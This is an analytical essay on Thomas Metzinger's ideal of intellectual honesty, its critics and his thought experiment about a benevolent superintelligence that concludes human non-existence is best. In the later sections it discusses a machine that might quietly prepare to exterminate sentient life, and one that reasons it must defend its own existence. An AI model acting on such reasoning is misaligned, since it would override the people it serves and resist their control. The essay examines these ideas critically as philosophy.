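# Thomas Metzinger on intellectual honesty, existence bias and ethics washing in AI

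## What does Metzinger mean by intellectual honesty?

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses "intellectual honesty" to mean refusing to lie to oneself. In everyday speech the phrase mostly concerns how people deal with others, such as quoting an opponent fairly or admitting a mistake. Metzinger starts with whether a person privately adopts a belief because the evidence supports it or because it feels good. He treats this as a moral matter, close to the core of morality. He developed the idea in an essay about meditation and religion. Later he turned to AI, with a thought experiment about a superintelligence that comes to favour human non-existence and a public attack on the European Union's AI ethics guidelines as "ethics washing".

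Metzinger's website lists his main fields as philosophy of mind, cognitive science and applied ethics. He was full professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz until 2019, president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness from 2009 to 2011, and a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. His best-known contribution is the self-model theory. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) holds that no selves exist as things in the world, only the experience of being a self, which the brain produces by running an internal model of the whole organism. Lang and Viertbauer (2026), in their *Editorial* to a journal issue on his work, explain that, according to the theory, people believe they are selves because they do not recognise the model as a model.

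Metzinger's essay *Spiritualität und intellektuelle Redlichkeit* (2013) grew out of a question he left open in the closing pages of *The Ego Tunnel* (2009), a popular book on consciousness research. There he asked whether intellectual honesty and spirituality could ever go together. He returned to the question in a lecture in Berlin on 27 November 2010, at the end of a conference on meditation and science, and then expanded the lecture into the essay. The German text came out in January 2013, an English version followed within months, and the current English text dates from July 2017.

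In *Spirituality and Intellectual Honesty*, Metzinger (2017) describes two upheavals in how people see themselves. Through climate change, they are learning that they can understand a danger and still fail to act on it. Neuroscience and evolutionary psychology are also giving them a biological picture of their own minds, which many experience as an insult. Metzinger asks whether a spiritual outlook can survive both upheavals without self-deception. He warns that his reflections are "below the level of academic philosophy" in both their history and their argument, and that his remarks on honesty are coarser than epistemologists today would accept. He accepted these limitations so that anyone could read the essay.

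### The definition

Metzinger defines intellectual honesty as "not being willing to lie to oneself". He says it requires an unconditional will to truth and knowledge, including self-knowledge, even when the result is unpleasant or contradicts received doctrine. It also requires not pretending to know, or to be able to know, what nobody can know.

Metzinger's first requirement calls for curiosity and his second for restraint, and a person can meet either one while failing the other. Someone who never claims more than the evidence allows, but avoids evidence that might be painful, fails the first. An eager inquirer fails the second by settling a question too early because they cannot bear to leave it open. In Metzinger's view, an intellectually honest person can still hold a false belief, provided they formed it in good faith and stay open to correction.

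Metzinger is somewhat inconsistent about what intellectual honesty requires. In the Berlin lecture he said that being honest "does not mean that one cannot believe anything different" from the experts, only that one acknowledges the current state of research. Elsewhere in the lecture, and again in the essay, he says that honesty involves having only evidence-based beliefs and not letting thought serve emotional needs. A man who believes he will meet his dead wife again, but freely admits that almost no consciousness researcher thinks this possible, passes the first standard but fails the second. Metzinger's harsher judgments, above all those of organised religion, depend on the second standard.

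### Why lying to oneself is a moral matter

Metzinger calls self-deception a moral failing, whereas most people would call it a weakness or a misfortune. He bases this on the idea that believing is partly something people do.

A belief may arise without being chosen, like the thought that crosses someone's mind when they hear a noise downstairs. But Metzinger counts endorsing that thought, by holding on to it and treating it as one's own, as a separate inner action from which a person can refrain. In the lecture, he calls the skill of regulating one's own beliefs "doxastic autoregulation". It belongs with two better-known skills, regulating emotion and controlling attention. Infants acquire those two slowly, and he thinks many adults never fully master regulating their beliefs.

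A person has integrity to the extent that their actions match the values they have adopted as their own. If endorsing a belief is an action, then integrity applies to it too, and a person who acts well in public but cheats in private thought has a divided character. Metzinger's ethics of inner action holds that mental acts can be judged morally, much as outward acts can. The pursuit of intellectual integrity is therefore part of the pursuit of moral integrity.

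In *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Chignell imagines a parent who comes home to a suspicious smell. The teenage son says he has taken up meditation and has been burning incense. The parent has moderate but not compelling evidence that he is smoking cannabis, and knows that thinking of him as a drug user would damage their relationship. Chignell uses the case to show that it might be prudent to believe the son or to form no view.

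On Metzinger's account, the parent is not at fault for having the comforting thought "it's only incense", but would be at fault for believing it because it is comforting. Believing the opposite would be no better, since the evidence does not settle that either. The honest position is something like "I suspect it and I don't know", and the will to truth also requires that the parent not deliberately avoid finding out. Forming no view is honest if the evidence is really inconclusive, but not if the parent keeps the question open because the answer might hurt.

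One weakness in the argument is that if integrity only means living by one's own values, a person who had sincerely adopted comfort as their highest value could deceive themselves without losing their integrity. Metzinger responds with what he calls the principle of self-respect, which holds that the desire to know is the only option for people who do not want to give up their dignity. His appeal to consistency therefore depends on a further claim about what a self-respecting person must care about, which he mostly asserts rather than argues for. He also assumes that people have a useful degree of control over their beliefs, which many philosophers dispute.

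### Locke, Kant, Nietzsche and Clifford

Metzinger presents intellectual honesty as an ideal that developed over a long time in Western thought. He picks out four stages, over which a duty to God gradually becomes a duty to oneself.

John Locke argued in 1690 that a person who believes without reasons disobeys God, who gave people their "discerning Faculties" to keep them out of error. Metzinger adds that if God is a person with intentions, he cannot want people merely to believe in him; he must want them to try to find out. Locke also thought that some questions, such as the immortality of the soul, lie beyond the powers God gave to human beings. His account therefore already contains both of Metzinger's requirements, obligation and modesty, in religious form.

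In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant called truthfulness a duty that man owes to himself as a moral being, and he named its violation the "inner lie". His example, which Metzinger showed on a slide in Berlin, is a lover who wants to find only good qualities in the beloved and so becomes blind to obvious faults. Kant counts this as a breach of duty even if nobody else suffers from it, and he traces it to a lack of conscientiousness. Because the Latin *conscientia* once covered both conscience and consciousness, Metzinger can describe the inner lie as a kind of unawareness, a failure to watch one's own mind. That reading supports his later argument about meditation. Kant's view of evidence supports Metzinger less well. As Chignell points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that some very important matters deserve firm assent on practical grounds even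 where sufficient evidence is out of reach. Metzinger adopts Kant's account of sincerity and leaves this part of the doctrine aside.

Friedrich Nietzsche wrote of an "intellectual conscience", a conscience behind the ordinary one, and saw honesty as the last virtue of the Greek and Christian tradition. Christianity had trained people to be truthful before God. Once they applied that training to Christianity itself, the religious interpretation of truthfulness destroyed itself. Metzinger takes from this the idea that honesty is a form of asceticism, in which people give up emotional security. For him, honesty means admitting that there is no good evidence or argument for God's existence, that human beings are wholly mortal, and that evolution has left them with a tendency to deceive themselves.

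The last figure, the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford, turned the ideal into a rule. His essay "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) opens with a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unsound, talks himself out of his doubts, sells the tickets and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he came to believe it by stifling his doubts. He would be just as guilty, Clifford says, if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Metzinger also attributes to him a second principle, that it is equally wrong to ignore or carelessly dismiss relevant evidence, but this is a later formulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the wording to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who in 1996 summed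 up what Clifford says about people who avoid inconvenient books and company.

Philosophers call this position evidentialism. Metzinger sets it against two rivals: dogmatism, the view that one may keep a belief simply because one already has it, and fideism, the view that faith is legitimate without evidence or even against it. In the lecture Metzinger put the moral case in three lines:

1. We have an epistemic obligation (one that concerns knowledge) to possess sufficient evidence for all our beliefs.
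2. We have a moral obligation to uphold our epistemic obligations.
3. So we have a moral obligation to possess sufficient evidence for all our beliefs.

The argument is valid, and its success depends almost entirely on the second line. Clifford supported that line by pointing to harm to other people, such as the passengers his shipowner wrongs. According to The Encyclopedia of Philosophy of Religion (2021), he thought that careless belief does unavoidable social damage, partly because it signals to others that the believer does not care about truth and so makes them more willing to deceive. Metzinger's reason is that the self-deceiver, like Kant's lover, first of all wrongs himself, because anyone who believes without evidence loses integrity and mental autonomy even if nobody else is harmed.

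### Religion, spirituality and science

In the essay, Metzinger mainly aims to connect intellectual honesty with spirituality, and he defends three theses. The transcript of the Berlin lecture records murmuring in the hall after the first thesis.

1. The opposite of religion is spirituality, and not science.
2. Intellectual honesty is a special case of the spiritual stance.
3. In their purest forms, science and spirituality come from the same basic norm.

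Metzinger's account of intellectual honesty depends on how he defines "spirituality". He leaves out angels, souls and doctrines and looks at what people who call themselves spiritual in Western countries mostly do, which is practise silent sitting meditation, yoga or tai chi, or take secular mindfulness courses. From this he concludes that spirituality is an epistemic stance, a way of being intent on knowledge, and that spiritual people "do not want to believe, but to know". They seek knowledge of their own consciousness. It comes through attention and bodily experience, and they cannot put it into true sentences or prove it to anyone else. Metzinger admits that this leaves "very little" to say about it. The traditional test he reports for telling insight from delusion is whether the person's conduct shows ethical integrity.

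Metzinger also borrows the idea of incorruptibility from Jiddu Krishnamurti, whose followers had founded the Order of the Star in the East around him as the coming "World Teacher". Krishnamurti dissolved the order in August 1929 and declared that the only spirituality is "the incorruptibility of the self". For Metzinger, this means that a person cannot be corrupted by a guru, by a dogmatic rationalist or, above all, by their own wish for comfort.

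Metzinger defines religion by its dogmatism and fideism, and the first thesis follows from that definition. Religion in this sense protects beliefs that console people and hold groups together, whereas spirituality gives up consolation for the sake of insight. He calls the definition "admittedly simplistic", and it counts much of the New Age scene as religion, since its followers want pleasant feelings and certainty, while small groups inside the churches may count as spiritual. The definition also explains his most provocative remark, that theologians and representatives of organised religions "simply cannot have" intellectual honesty. A theologian who followed the evidence wherever it led would no longer be speaking for religion in his sense. The definitions don't settle how far the remark applies to actual theologians.

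The second thesis, that intellectual honesty is a special case of the spiritual stance, is harder to pin down. Honesty about belief concerns claims that can be put into sentences, but spiritual knowledge, as Metzinger describes it, does not. At a more abstract level, each is an ethics of inner action for the sake of knowledge, which a meditator pursues through silent attention and a critical thinker through argument and evidence. The thesis therefore holds only if "spiritual" already covers both.

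The norm that science shares with spirituality has two parts, an unconditional desire for truth and absolute truthfulness towards oneself. Metzinger illustrates the first with the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who he says held that researchers make contact with reality at the moment when a hypothesis fails. Metzinger sees a similarity between a scientist who welcomes that moment and a meditator who gives up a flattering picture of herself. He accepts that the two activities differ in other respects, since science is a global, organised enterprise that publishes its results, while spirituality is solitary and usually quiet.

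Metzinger also draws on Popper's point that a rationalist who accepts only what argument or experience can defend has to reject that very principle, since neither can defend it. He concludes that the decision to be rational has no final justification, and he warns more than once that intellectual honesty could itself become an ideology.

### How meditation is supposed to help

If endorsing a belief is an act, people need to notice when they do it, and usually they don't. They follow a thought, and a minute later it has become their opinion. Metzinger uses the term mental autonomy for the ability they lack, which is to control their own mental acts as they ordinarily control their bodily movements. He draws on research into mind wandering, the drifting of attention away from whatever a person is doing. On his reading, people lose mental autonomy many hundreds of times a day and lack it for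 about two thirds of their conscious lives.

Metzinger argues that mindfulness meditation is the exact opposite of mind wandering. The practitioner attends lightly to the present, notices when a thought has come up, and lets it go without acting on it. Regular practice is meant to improve impulse control and make people aware of how automatically they identify with their thoughts. The parent who noticed the suspicious smell would then have a better chance of catching "it's only incense" while it was still just a thought.

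Metzinger claims only that meditation cultivates the preconditions of rational thought. His caution is warranted, because his figures measure how often attention slips, not how well people weigh evidence once they are paying attention, and a calm, attentive person can still reason badly. He is bolder about policy, and wants secular meditation classes in all schools and universities because he thinks a free society depends on its citizens' mental autonomy. Metzinger (2024) widens the proposal in *The Elephant and the Blind*, calling for a "culture of consciousness" that values and cultivates its members' mental states in an ethical and evidence-based way.

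## Does the case for this ideal hold up?

Metzinger applies his ideal to three beliefs that console many people: that God exists, that the dead live on, and that meditation can end in enlightenment. He then draws on research on evolution and the fear of death to explain why people come to hold such beliefs so easily. Critics dispute his treatment of religion, and a large replication has since failed to reproduce the result of a standard experiment on the fear of death.

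### God and the burden of proof

Metzinger maintains that 2,500 years of Western philosophy have produced no convincing argument for God's existence, and that mystical experiences are not evidence in any strict sense. He thinks the common response of withholding judgment is too easy, because the burden of proof is on whoever makes the positive claim, and nobody would respect an "Easter Bunny agnostic". Believers who conclude that God exists because nobody has disproved it commit the fallacy known as the argument from ignorance.

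Metzinger leaves room for two kinds of agnostic. One declines to join the debate because nobody has given her a coherent definition of "God", an objection that applies equally to confident atheists and believers. The other finds the question unimportant because spiritual practice doesn't depend on having the right theory. This second position fits badly with the rest of the essay, since someone with an unconditional will to truth can hardly drop such a big question just because she can meditate without answering it.

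The Easter Bunny comparison also proves less than it seems to. In *Sind religiöse Einstellungen intellektuell unredlich?*, a critique of the 2023 book in which Metzinger reuses much of the essay, Weichlein (2024) asks whether the comparison is fair, given that Metzinger himself concedes that first-class philosophers disagree with him about God. People reject the Easter Bunny because they know who hides the eggs, and not just because proof is missing. A lack of evidence counts against a claim when the claim, if true, should have left evidence behind, and philosophers disagree about whether God would have done so. Without an argument that God would have left evidence, Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence supports suspending judgment, which Metzinger wants to rule out. He does cite a poll, which he calls non-representative, in which 72.8% of philosophers from leading departments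 considered themselves atheists. That is a clear majority, but presumably even more of them would deny that the Easter Bunny exists.

### Life after death and enlightenment

Metzinger's argument about life after death is more modest and rests on the current state of research. Very few philosophers of mind still defend substance dualism, the view that mind and body are separate things that could exist apart. He counts about nine solutions to the mind-body problem proposed since the Second World War and says none assumes personal survival. Neuroscientists are looking for the neural correlate of consciousness, the smallest set of brain properties sufficient to produce experience. Almost none of them expects perception, memory or thought to continue without it.

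The correlate could be sufficient for consciousness without being necessary, so finding it would not by itself rule out survival. But Metzinger doesn't need to rule it out. He admits that all these theories could be false, as almost all theories in history have turned out to be. Honesty only requires people to accept the current state of research, and not to infer that the soul probably exists from the fact that nobody has disproved it. It follows that any salvation spiritual people hope for has to happen within this life.

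Metzinger is just as strict with meditators. Reports of enlightenment from different cultures share only some features, and Buddhist philosophers have never agreed on what enlightenment is. Many reports describe the self disappearing, but if there was no longer a self, it is unclear who is reporting the experience, or how anyone can remember a state in which they did not exist as a conscious self. He concludes that such reports are self-contradictory and that there is no reason to believe them.

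This seems too quick, and his own self-model theory suggests why. If the self is something the brain represents, the representation could shut down while the organism stays awake and keeps storing memories. Once the representation resumed, the person would recall the episode as their own. The report "I had no self" would then be clumsy but not contradictory. Metzinger has since relied on testimony of this kind. As Weichlein notes, *The Elephant and the Blind* draws on more than 500 experience reports to study pure awareness, a state in which even the sense of self can disappear.

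Lang, Schramke and Knoll (2026), in *Meditation and Self-Awareness*, approach the puzzle through the "ubiquity thesis", which holds that every conscious state includes self-awareness. If that were true, nobody could have had a selfless experience to report. According to Lang and Viertbauer, the article draws on Metzinger to criticise the thesis and defends meditation as a source of philosophical insight only within limits. Those limits matter because the article also has to distinguish meditation from hallucination, suggestion and trance.

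### Evolved self-deception

Metzinger thinks people find it hard to judge such questions honestly because natural selection favoured some false beliefs. One of his examples is parenthood. Parents see their children as above average in looks and intelligence, and say that having them has made their lives better. The studies he cites find that parents have fewer positive feelings, more depression and less satisfying marriages than people without children. The illusion presumably helps them keep investing in their children.

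He also draws on the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers, who describe an evolutionary arms race between deceiving and detecting deception. Liars give themselves away through small bodily signals, but people who believe their own lie don't send those signals, so they deceive others better. The truth still has to be stored somewhere, and Metzinger suggests that the human self-model evolved partly to keep some knowledge out of consciousness.

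Some forms of self-deception work only in groups. Metzinger's own hypothesis is that early societies grew too large for their members to monitor one another, which made it easy to cheat. In his account, belief in a powerful, invisible person who sees everything solved this problem because members then felt watched even when no one else was around.

From this research he builds the concept of an adaptive delusional system. In psychiatry, a delusion is an obviously false belief that a person holds with great certainty and will not correct despite argument or evidence. A delusional system is a network of such beliefs, which many people can share. Metzinger calls it "adaptive" when it helps people cope with a new danger, such as the discovery that they will die. On his account, religion began with burial rites and ancestor cults, as a way of denying death. He calls religious beliefs "metaphysical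 placebos" that comfort individuals. But he holds that the loss of honesty also makes people less autonomous and less flexible, and that this has repeatedly led to dictatorship and war.

Metzinger's evolutionary account of religion isn't enough to justify calling religious belief "delusional". A delusion has to be false, and Metzinger grants that his whole account could be true and God could still exist. The charge of falsehood therefore rests on his earlier argument about the burden of proof. Weichlein adds a psychological objection. Studies distinguish defensive religiosity, which is associated with narrow-minded and intolerant thinking, from questing religiosity, which is associated with openness and intellectual modesty. Metzinger's description fits the defensive kind much better than the questing kind.

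The evolutionary story also affects blame. Metzinger says that people are not responsible for tendencies that a blind process built into their brains, and he remarks that evolutionary psychology has no "original sin". But once they learn about these tendencies, they have a duty to understand them as thoroughly as they can. Similarly, a driver who didn't cause her car to pull to the left still has to take the fault into account once a mechanic has told her about it.

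The comparison also shows why the duty is difficult. A driver can feel the car drifting, but self-deception depends on going unnoticed, and Metzinger himself warns that introspection can produce illusions. So besides meditation, people need outside evidence, including experiments and criticism from people who don't share their wishes.

### The evidence on death and worldviews

Metzinger relies on terror management theory to link religion to the fear of death. Its supporters argue that awareness of death conflicts with the instinct for self-preservation (which is related to what he later called existence bias) and could cause paralysing fear. They argue that people control this fear by holding on to a worldview that gives them security and self-esteem. Metzinger reports that the less people manage to repress the thought of death, the more strongly they identify with their ideology, and he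 describes the theory as "now well established by empirical research".

The standard experiment tests whether a reminder of death makes people defend their worldview. Howard, Alvarez and colleagues describe a version that Jeff Greenberg and colleagues published in 1994. After the researchers subtly led American participants to think about their own death, the participants more strongly favoured people with pro-American opinions over people with anti-American ones.

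Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated this study with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories, mainly to find out whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help. Some laboratories had that help and others did not. According to the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* page, the organisers had looked for a finding that was likely to replicate but might depend on know-how that outsiders lack. The effect did not appear under any condition, so they could not tell whether the know-how mattered.

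In the final 2022 report, the death reminder shifted average answers by about 7% of a standard deviation overall (g = 0.07), with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−0.03 to 0.17). Klein and colleagues concluded that the 1994 result either was a false positive or depends on conditions that nobody yet understands or that no longer exist.

Other researchers then reanalysed the data under many assumptions, and Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most of the analyses count against the effect. The wider literature is large but of doubtful quality. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a sceptic's blog post on a new review of more than 800 studies, suggests that the review may discredit the theory for good. That verdict is harsh, and at least one long-standing opponent of the theory has repeatedly found the effect in his own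 laboratory, so the effect may still be real in some settings.

Another part of the theory has done better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories across 11 countries and confirmed that a reminder of death can bring death-related thoughts to mind. The effect was strongest when researchers measured it without a delay. It is still in doubt whether those thoughts make people cling to their worldview, which is the link Metzinger needs.

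The failed replication does limited damage to his argument. He can still say that religion comforts people, and his account of self-deception also draws on other research. His moral claim does not depend on terror management, since Clifford's shipowner would be just as guilty if nobody had ever feared death. But the idea that worldviews buffer people against that fear now has weak experimental support. Metzinger could not have known this in 2017, but he uses the theory again in the 2023 book, after the replication. He takes from Clifford the rule that nobody may ignore relevant evidence, and under that rule anyone who repeats the claim now should mention the failure.

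### James and the beliefs that cannot wait

The American philosopher and psychologist William James gave the classic answer to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). James agreed that people should usually wait for evidence, but he made an exception for choices that are live (both options seem possible to the person), forced (declining to choose amounts to choosing one of them) and momentous (a lot depends on the outcome). He thought people may let their hopes and feelings decide such a choice if evidence cannot settle it.

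James also pointed out that "believe the truth" and "avoid error" are different commands. Someone who believes nothing will never be wrong, but will miss many truths. James thought Clifford had put the fear of error first, and that this preference was itself a matter of temperament. This matters for Metzinger because he asks for both an unconditional will to truth and a refusal to claim more than anyone can know, but doesn't say what should happen when the two conflict.

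One of James's examples is friendship. A person who waits for proof that a new acquaintance likes them will seem cold and may never make a friend, whereas someone who assumes they are liked helps to make it true. Metzinger's best reply is that people can act without believing. A person can be warm to a new acquaintance and still admit, "I don't know whether she likes me." In the essay, Metzinger says something similar about the climate crisis. He thinks people should hold on to their values even if they do not expect to succeed.

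This reply covers most practical cases, but perhaps not all, since some people may be unable to act warmly or bravely while they doubt. It also works better against religious belief than against trust between friends, because trusting someone can help create a friendship, but believing in God cannot make God exist. James thought that evidence for God might be available only to people who first show some willingness to believe. Metzinger would have to treat that as an ordinary hypothesis, which a person can explore through practice without believing it first.

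### Does the rule pass its own test?

Under Clifford's rule, it is always wrong to believe something without sufficient evidence, but no experiment shows that this is true. If there isn't sufficient evidence for the rule, then believing it is wrong by the rule's own standard.

Metzinger answers by conceding, as Popper did, that the decision to be rational has no final justification. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper admitted that nobody can argue a person into being rational if that person doesn't already care about arguments, and he called the first step an irrational faith in reason. Popper's critical rationalism, which Metzinger describes as "weak and modest", keeps the rational method without claiming to have proved it.

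The ideal survives the admission as a commitment, but it becomes harder to condemn people who start from a different one. A fideist can say that she too began with a decision nobody can prove correct. Metzinger can still reply that the critical rationalist keeps exposing his beliefs to criticism, including his belief in reason, while the fideist reserves the right to ignore counterarguments. That is a good reason to prefer the rationalist's attitude, but only for people who already value criticism. Weichlein asks whether Metzinger has himself begun to preach with religious zeal.

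### Religion by definition

Metzinger's remark that theologians cannot be intellectually honest follows from how he defines religion. Weichlein calls the underlying distinction between religion and spirituality stipulative and therefore arbitrary. Metzinger could answer that he means a particular attitude and that its name doesn't matter much, but then someone would have to find out how many theologians have that attitude.

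Gäb (2023), in *Was ist atheistische Spiritualität?*, compares Metzinger with three other writers on spirituality without God and finds that they share an insight into selflessness. He argues that a believer can reach the same insight indirectly, for instance by losing herself completely in God, so religion is neither necessary for spirituality nor an obstacle to it. In an English chapter of Gäb and Reisinger (2024), *Philosophie der Spiritualität*, he adds that religion is hard to define and that its border with spirituality is blurry. His evidence includes surveys in which more people call themselves both spiritual and religious than spiritual only.

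Weichlein also finds a contradiction in Metzinger, who demands evidence for every belief yet credits meditators with knowledge that they can neither put into words nor justify. The best defence is that Clifford's rule applies only to beliefs, so a meditator who claims nothing doesn't break it. Metzinger does say that anyone who publicly claims such knowledge has to explain what the insight is. Religious mystics can use the same defence, though, as long as they don't turn their experience into doctrine.

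In June 2024 Metzinger discussed these questions with theologians and philosophers of religion at a symposium in Vienna. The *Zeitschrift für Theologie und Philosophie* published the revised papers in March 2026. Lang and Viertbauer, who edited the issue, report that Patricia Schöllhorn-Gaar found a tension between mystical states without content and the ethical programme Metzinger wants to connect with them. Charlotte Gauvry tested his account of minimal experience against the cases of patients who had one half of their brain surgically disconnected.

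Viertbauer (2026) makes the most direct attack on the contrast between religion and spirituality in *On Perception and Pure Consciousness*. He argues that Metzinger equates religion with theism and science with naturalism, and so treats religion as a pre-scientific theory about God and the soul. He opposes this with the view of the Protestant theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834), who understood religion as *Anschauung*, a direct intuition of the universe, joined with feeling. Spiritual experience can have a place within religion understood this way.

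This objection partly fails against the essay's official definition, which defines religion by how people hold their beliefs and not by whether they believe in a god. Metzinger could therefore count an undogmatic follower of Schleiermacher as spiritual. But his examples against religion are mostly God, the soul and the denial of death, and these don't count against Schleiermacher's kind of religion. If Metzinger accepts it as spirituality, he has to give up the blanket claim about theologians, since Schleiermacher was one of the most influential of them.

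Metzinger's *Replik* (2026) closes the issue and, at 34 pages, is longer than any of the articles it responds to. In the German abstract, he names Viertbauer among his critics but says that he takes up only "some" of their objections, focusing on minimal phenomenal experience, his term for the simplest form of consciousness. The abstract does not mention religion, so it leaves open whether he answers Viertbauer on this point.

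## What is existence bias, and what does the anti-natalist superintelligence show?

If evolution has built self-deception into human minds, a mind with a different origin might judge human life more accurately than people can. Metzinger (2017) turned this idea into a thought experiment in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, an essay for the website Edge. He imagines a superintelligence (an artificial system that surpasses humans at every kind of thinking) that cares about people. It studies them closely and concludes that it would be better if no more of them came into existence. Philosophers call this view anti-natalism, which holds that coming into existence has negative value or that procreation is wrong.

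### The argument in steps

Metzinger tells a story, but the reasoning in it has six steps:

1. The superintelligence is benevolent. It respects human interests and the values its makers gave it, and it surpasses humans in moral reasoning as well as in factual knowledge.
2. Sentient beings suffer far more often than they notice, and their lives almost never reach a positive or even a neutral balance.
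3. Preventing suffering matters more than producing joy. Human values already contain this ranking, although people are unaware of it.
4. No being can suffer from its own non-existence.
5. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
6. Humans cannot see this, because an evolved existence bias makes them cling to life.

The sixth step is meant to explain away disagreement with the conclusion, not to add support to the fifth step. Nearly everyone would reject the conclusion, and such wide disagreement would normally count against it. The disagreement counts for much less if a bias produces it.

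The fourth step supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because a being that never exists suffers nothing but also enjoys nothing. David Benatar, a leading anti-natalist, treats these two absences differently. Torres (2025) explains in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Benatar counts the absence of pain as good and the absence of pleasure as merely not bad. On his view, birth is always a net harm, even if the life is very happy. Metzinger's machine instead adds up the pleasure and suffering in lives and finds a negative total, so its conclusion depends on the second and third steps.

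### What Metzinger disclaims

Metzinger calls the scenario a "cognitive tool" for keeping the public debate about AI from becoming shallow. He doesn't assign it a probability or a date. The trouble in his scenario arises because the machine understands human values correctly and takes them seriously, whereas the usual worry is that a powerful machine will have the wrong goals or will pursue badly specified ones with disastrous results.

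He also says that anti-natalists generally do not want to kill anyone. They want people to stop having children, so that humanity ends peacefully. Yet the second, third and fourth steps apply to the living as much as to the unborn, since a person who dies painlessly in their sleep does not suffer from non-existence either. Metzinger had already described this danger in *Suffering* (2016) as the "problem of the benevolent anti-natalist robot", a machine that silently prepares to exterminate all sentient life for purely ethical reasons. That chapter also describes a milder policy, based on respect for an individual right to exist, which spares the living and prevents only new lives. In the 2017 scenario, only the first step, the machine's respect for human interests, stops it from killing the living.

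Even a peaceful end to humanity is controversial. Torres considers an AI that persuades everyone to stop having children. Some philosophers, including Torres, think extinction is bad only if it involves suffering or early death, so they would not object if everyone freely accepted good arguments for stopping. Others also count the loss of everything the future could have held. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Metzinger predicts that humans would immediately declare war on the machine. In the German version of the essay, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), he adds that the machine would know of this risk in advance.

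In his last disclaimer, Metzinger denies that there are moral facts. He holds that a sentence such as "One should always minimise suffering" is neither true nor false. The machine is a moral authority only because it is better than people at working out what their own desires and intuitions imply, and at making them consistent.

### The craving for existence

Existence bias is Metzinger's name for an evolved tendency to prolong one's own existence even when this is irrational or against one's interest. He thinks people fall back on staying alive whenever they are unsure what to do. For example, a dying patient might insist on another painful treatment to gain a few days that she expects to be miserable. Evolution selected for copying genes, and survival is usually the way to do that, but Metzinger (2021) notes in *Artificial Suffering* that people sometimes sacrifice themselves for their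 children or their tribe.

Scott Eidelman and two other psychologists had already used the term "existence bias" in 2009 for the habit of treating a thing's mere existence as evidence that it is good. Someone has this bias if they think a law must be sensible because it has been in force for a century. Metzinger uses the term for an irrational clinging to life, as in the case of the dying patient. He separates the two meanings in 2021, and the distinction matters because experiments on people's fondness for the status quo don't show that they cling irrationally to life.

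Metzinger takes a mechanism for existence bias from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who theorizes that an organism's brain predicts that the organism will go on existing, and the organism then acts to make the prediction come true. For instance, a person's brain expects a normal body temperature. When she gets cold, she puts on a coat instead of revising the expectation, which produces new evidence that she is still alive and well. Metzinger wonders whether the feeling of being a self is a self-fulfilling prophecy of this kind. He links the mechanism to the craving for existence, which Buddhists have called *bhava-taṇhā* for 2,500 years and which he considers one of the deepest causes of suffering.

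This might explain why people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. In the German essay, Metzinger explains the term as *Überlebenstrieb*, "survival drive", and a drive can't be inaccurate the way a judgement can. To call it a bias, he needs an independent standard of what is in a person's interest, which he gets from his claims about suffering.

A strong wish to continue existing isn't always a leftover of evolution. Metzinger says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw no reason to go on. But a machine with almost any goal has such a reason, because it can't reach the goal once it is gone. In *Artificial Suffering*, he even imagines a conscious machine that attributes infinite value to itself as a rational agent and concludes that it has a duty to defend its existence, a conclusion that doesn't depend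 on natural selection.

### How much do people suffer?

The second step is a factual claim, and Metzinger has tried to collect some evidence for it. At Mainz he began a series of small pilot studies with advanced philosophy students. A server sent each student ten text messages a day, at random times, for a week. After each message, the student decided whether to take the moment just before it into an eternal afterlife that consisted only of replayed moments. The students picked between 0 and 36 moments each, with an average of 11.8, or almost 31% of the samples. In a second study, Metzinger's group left out the afterlife and asked only whether the students would like to relive the moment. They said yes to a little over 28% of the samples.

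Metzinger says that these "data" are not significant and that philosophy students are not a representative sample. Many messages also seem to have gone unanswered, since 11.8 is only 17% of 70. But even a larger study would have a problem, because a moment that isn't worth reliving isn't necessarily bad. Most people don't suffer while ironing, for example, but few would want to repeat an hour of it for ever.

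Metzinger replies that states people report as neutral often contain mild frustration, which they have stopped noticing because they feel unable to change it. He also treats the students' explanations, such as that writing a dissertation matters more than how one feels from moment to moment, as "cognitive confabulations". He may be right in some cases. But if he counts reports of contentment as self-deception and reports of neutrality as hidden suffering, no report could be evidence against the second step. He would need a way of measuring suffering that doesn't rely on what people say, and he admits nobody has one.

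The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whom Edge lists as a respondent to the essay, has a more cheerful evolutionary account. According to a review of his book *Soul Dust* in Standpoint, he thinks consciousness evolved to make life worth living. The reviewer objects that much of human experience is not enjoyable, and expects Humphrey to answer that consciousness succeeds well enough for natural selection. People's determination to stay alive fits both accounts, since they may find life good enough, as Humphrey thinks, or may fool themselves into thinking so.

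### How much does suffering count?

Even an exact measurement would not settle the matter. Suppose a life contains 60 units of joy and 40 of suffering, and let *w* be the weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of joy. The value of the life is then 60 − 40*w*, which is +20 at equal weights (*w* = 1), zero at *w* = 1.5 and −20 at *w* = 2.

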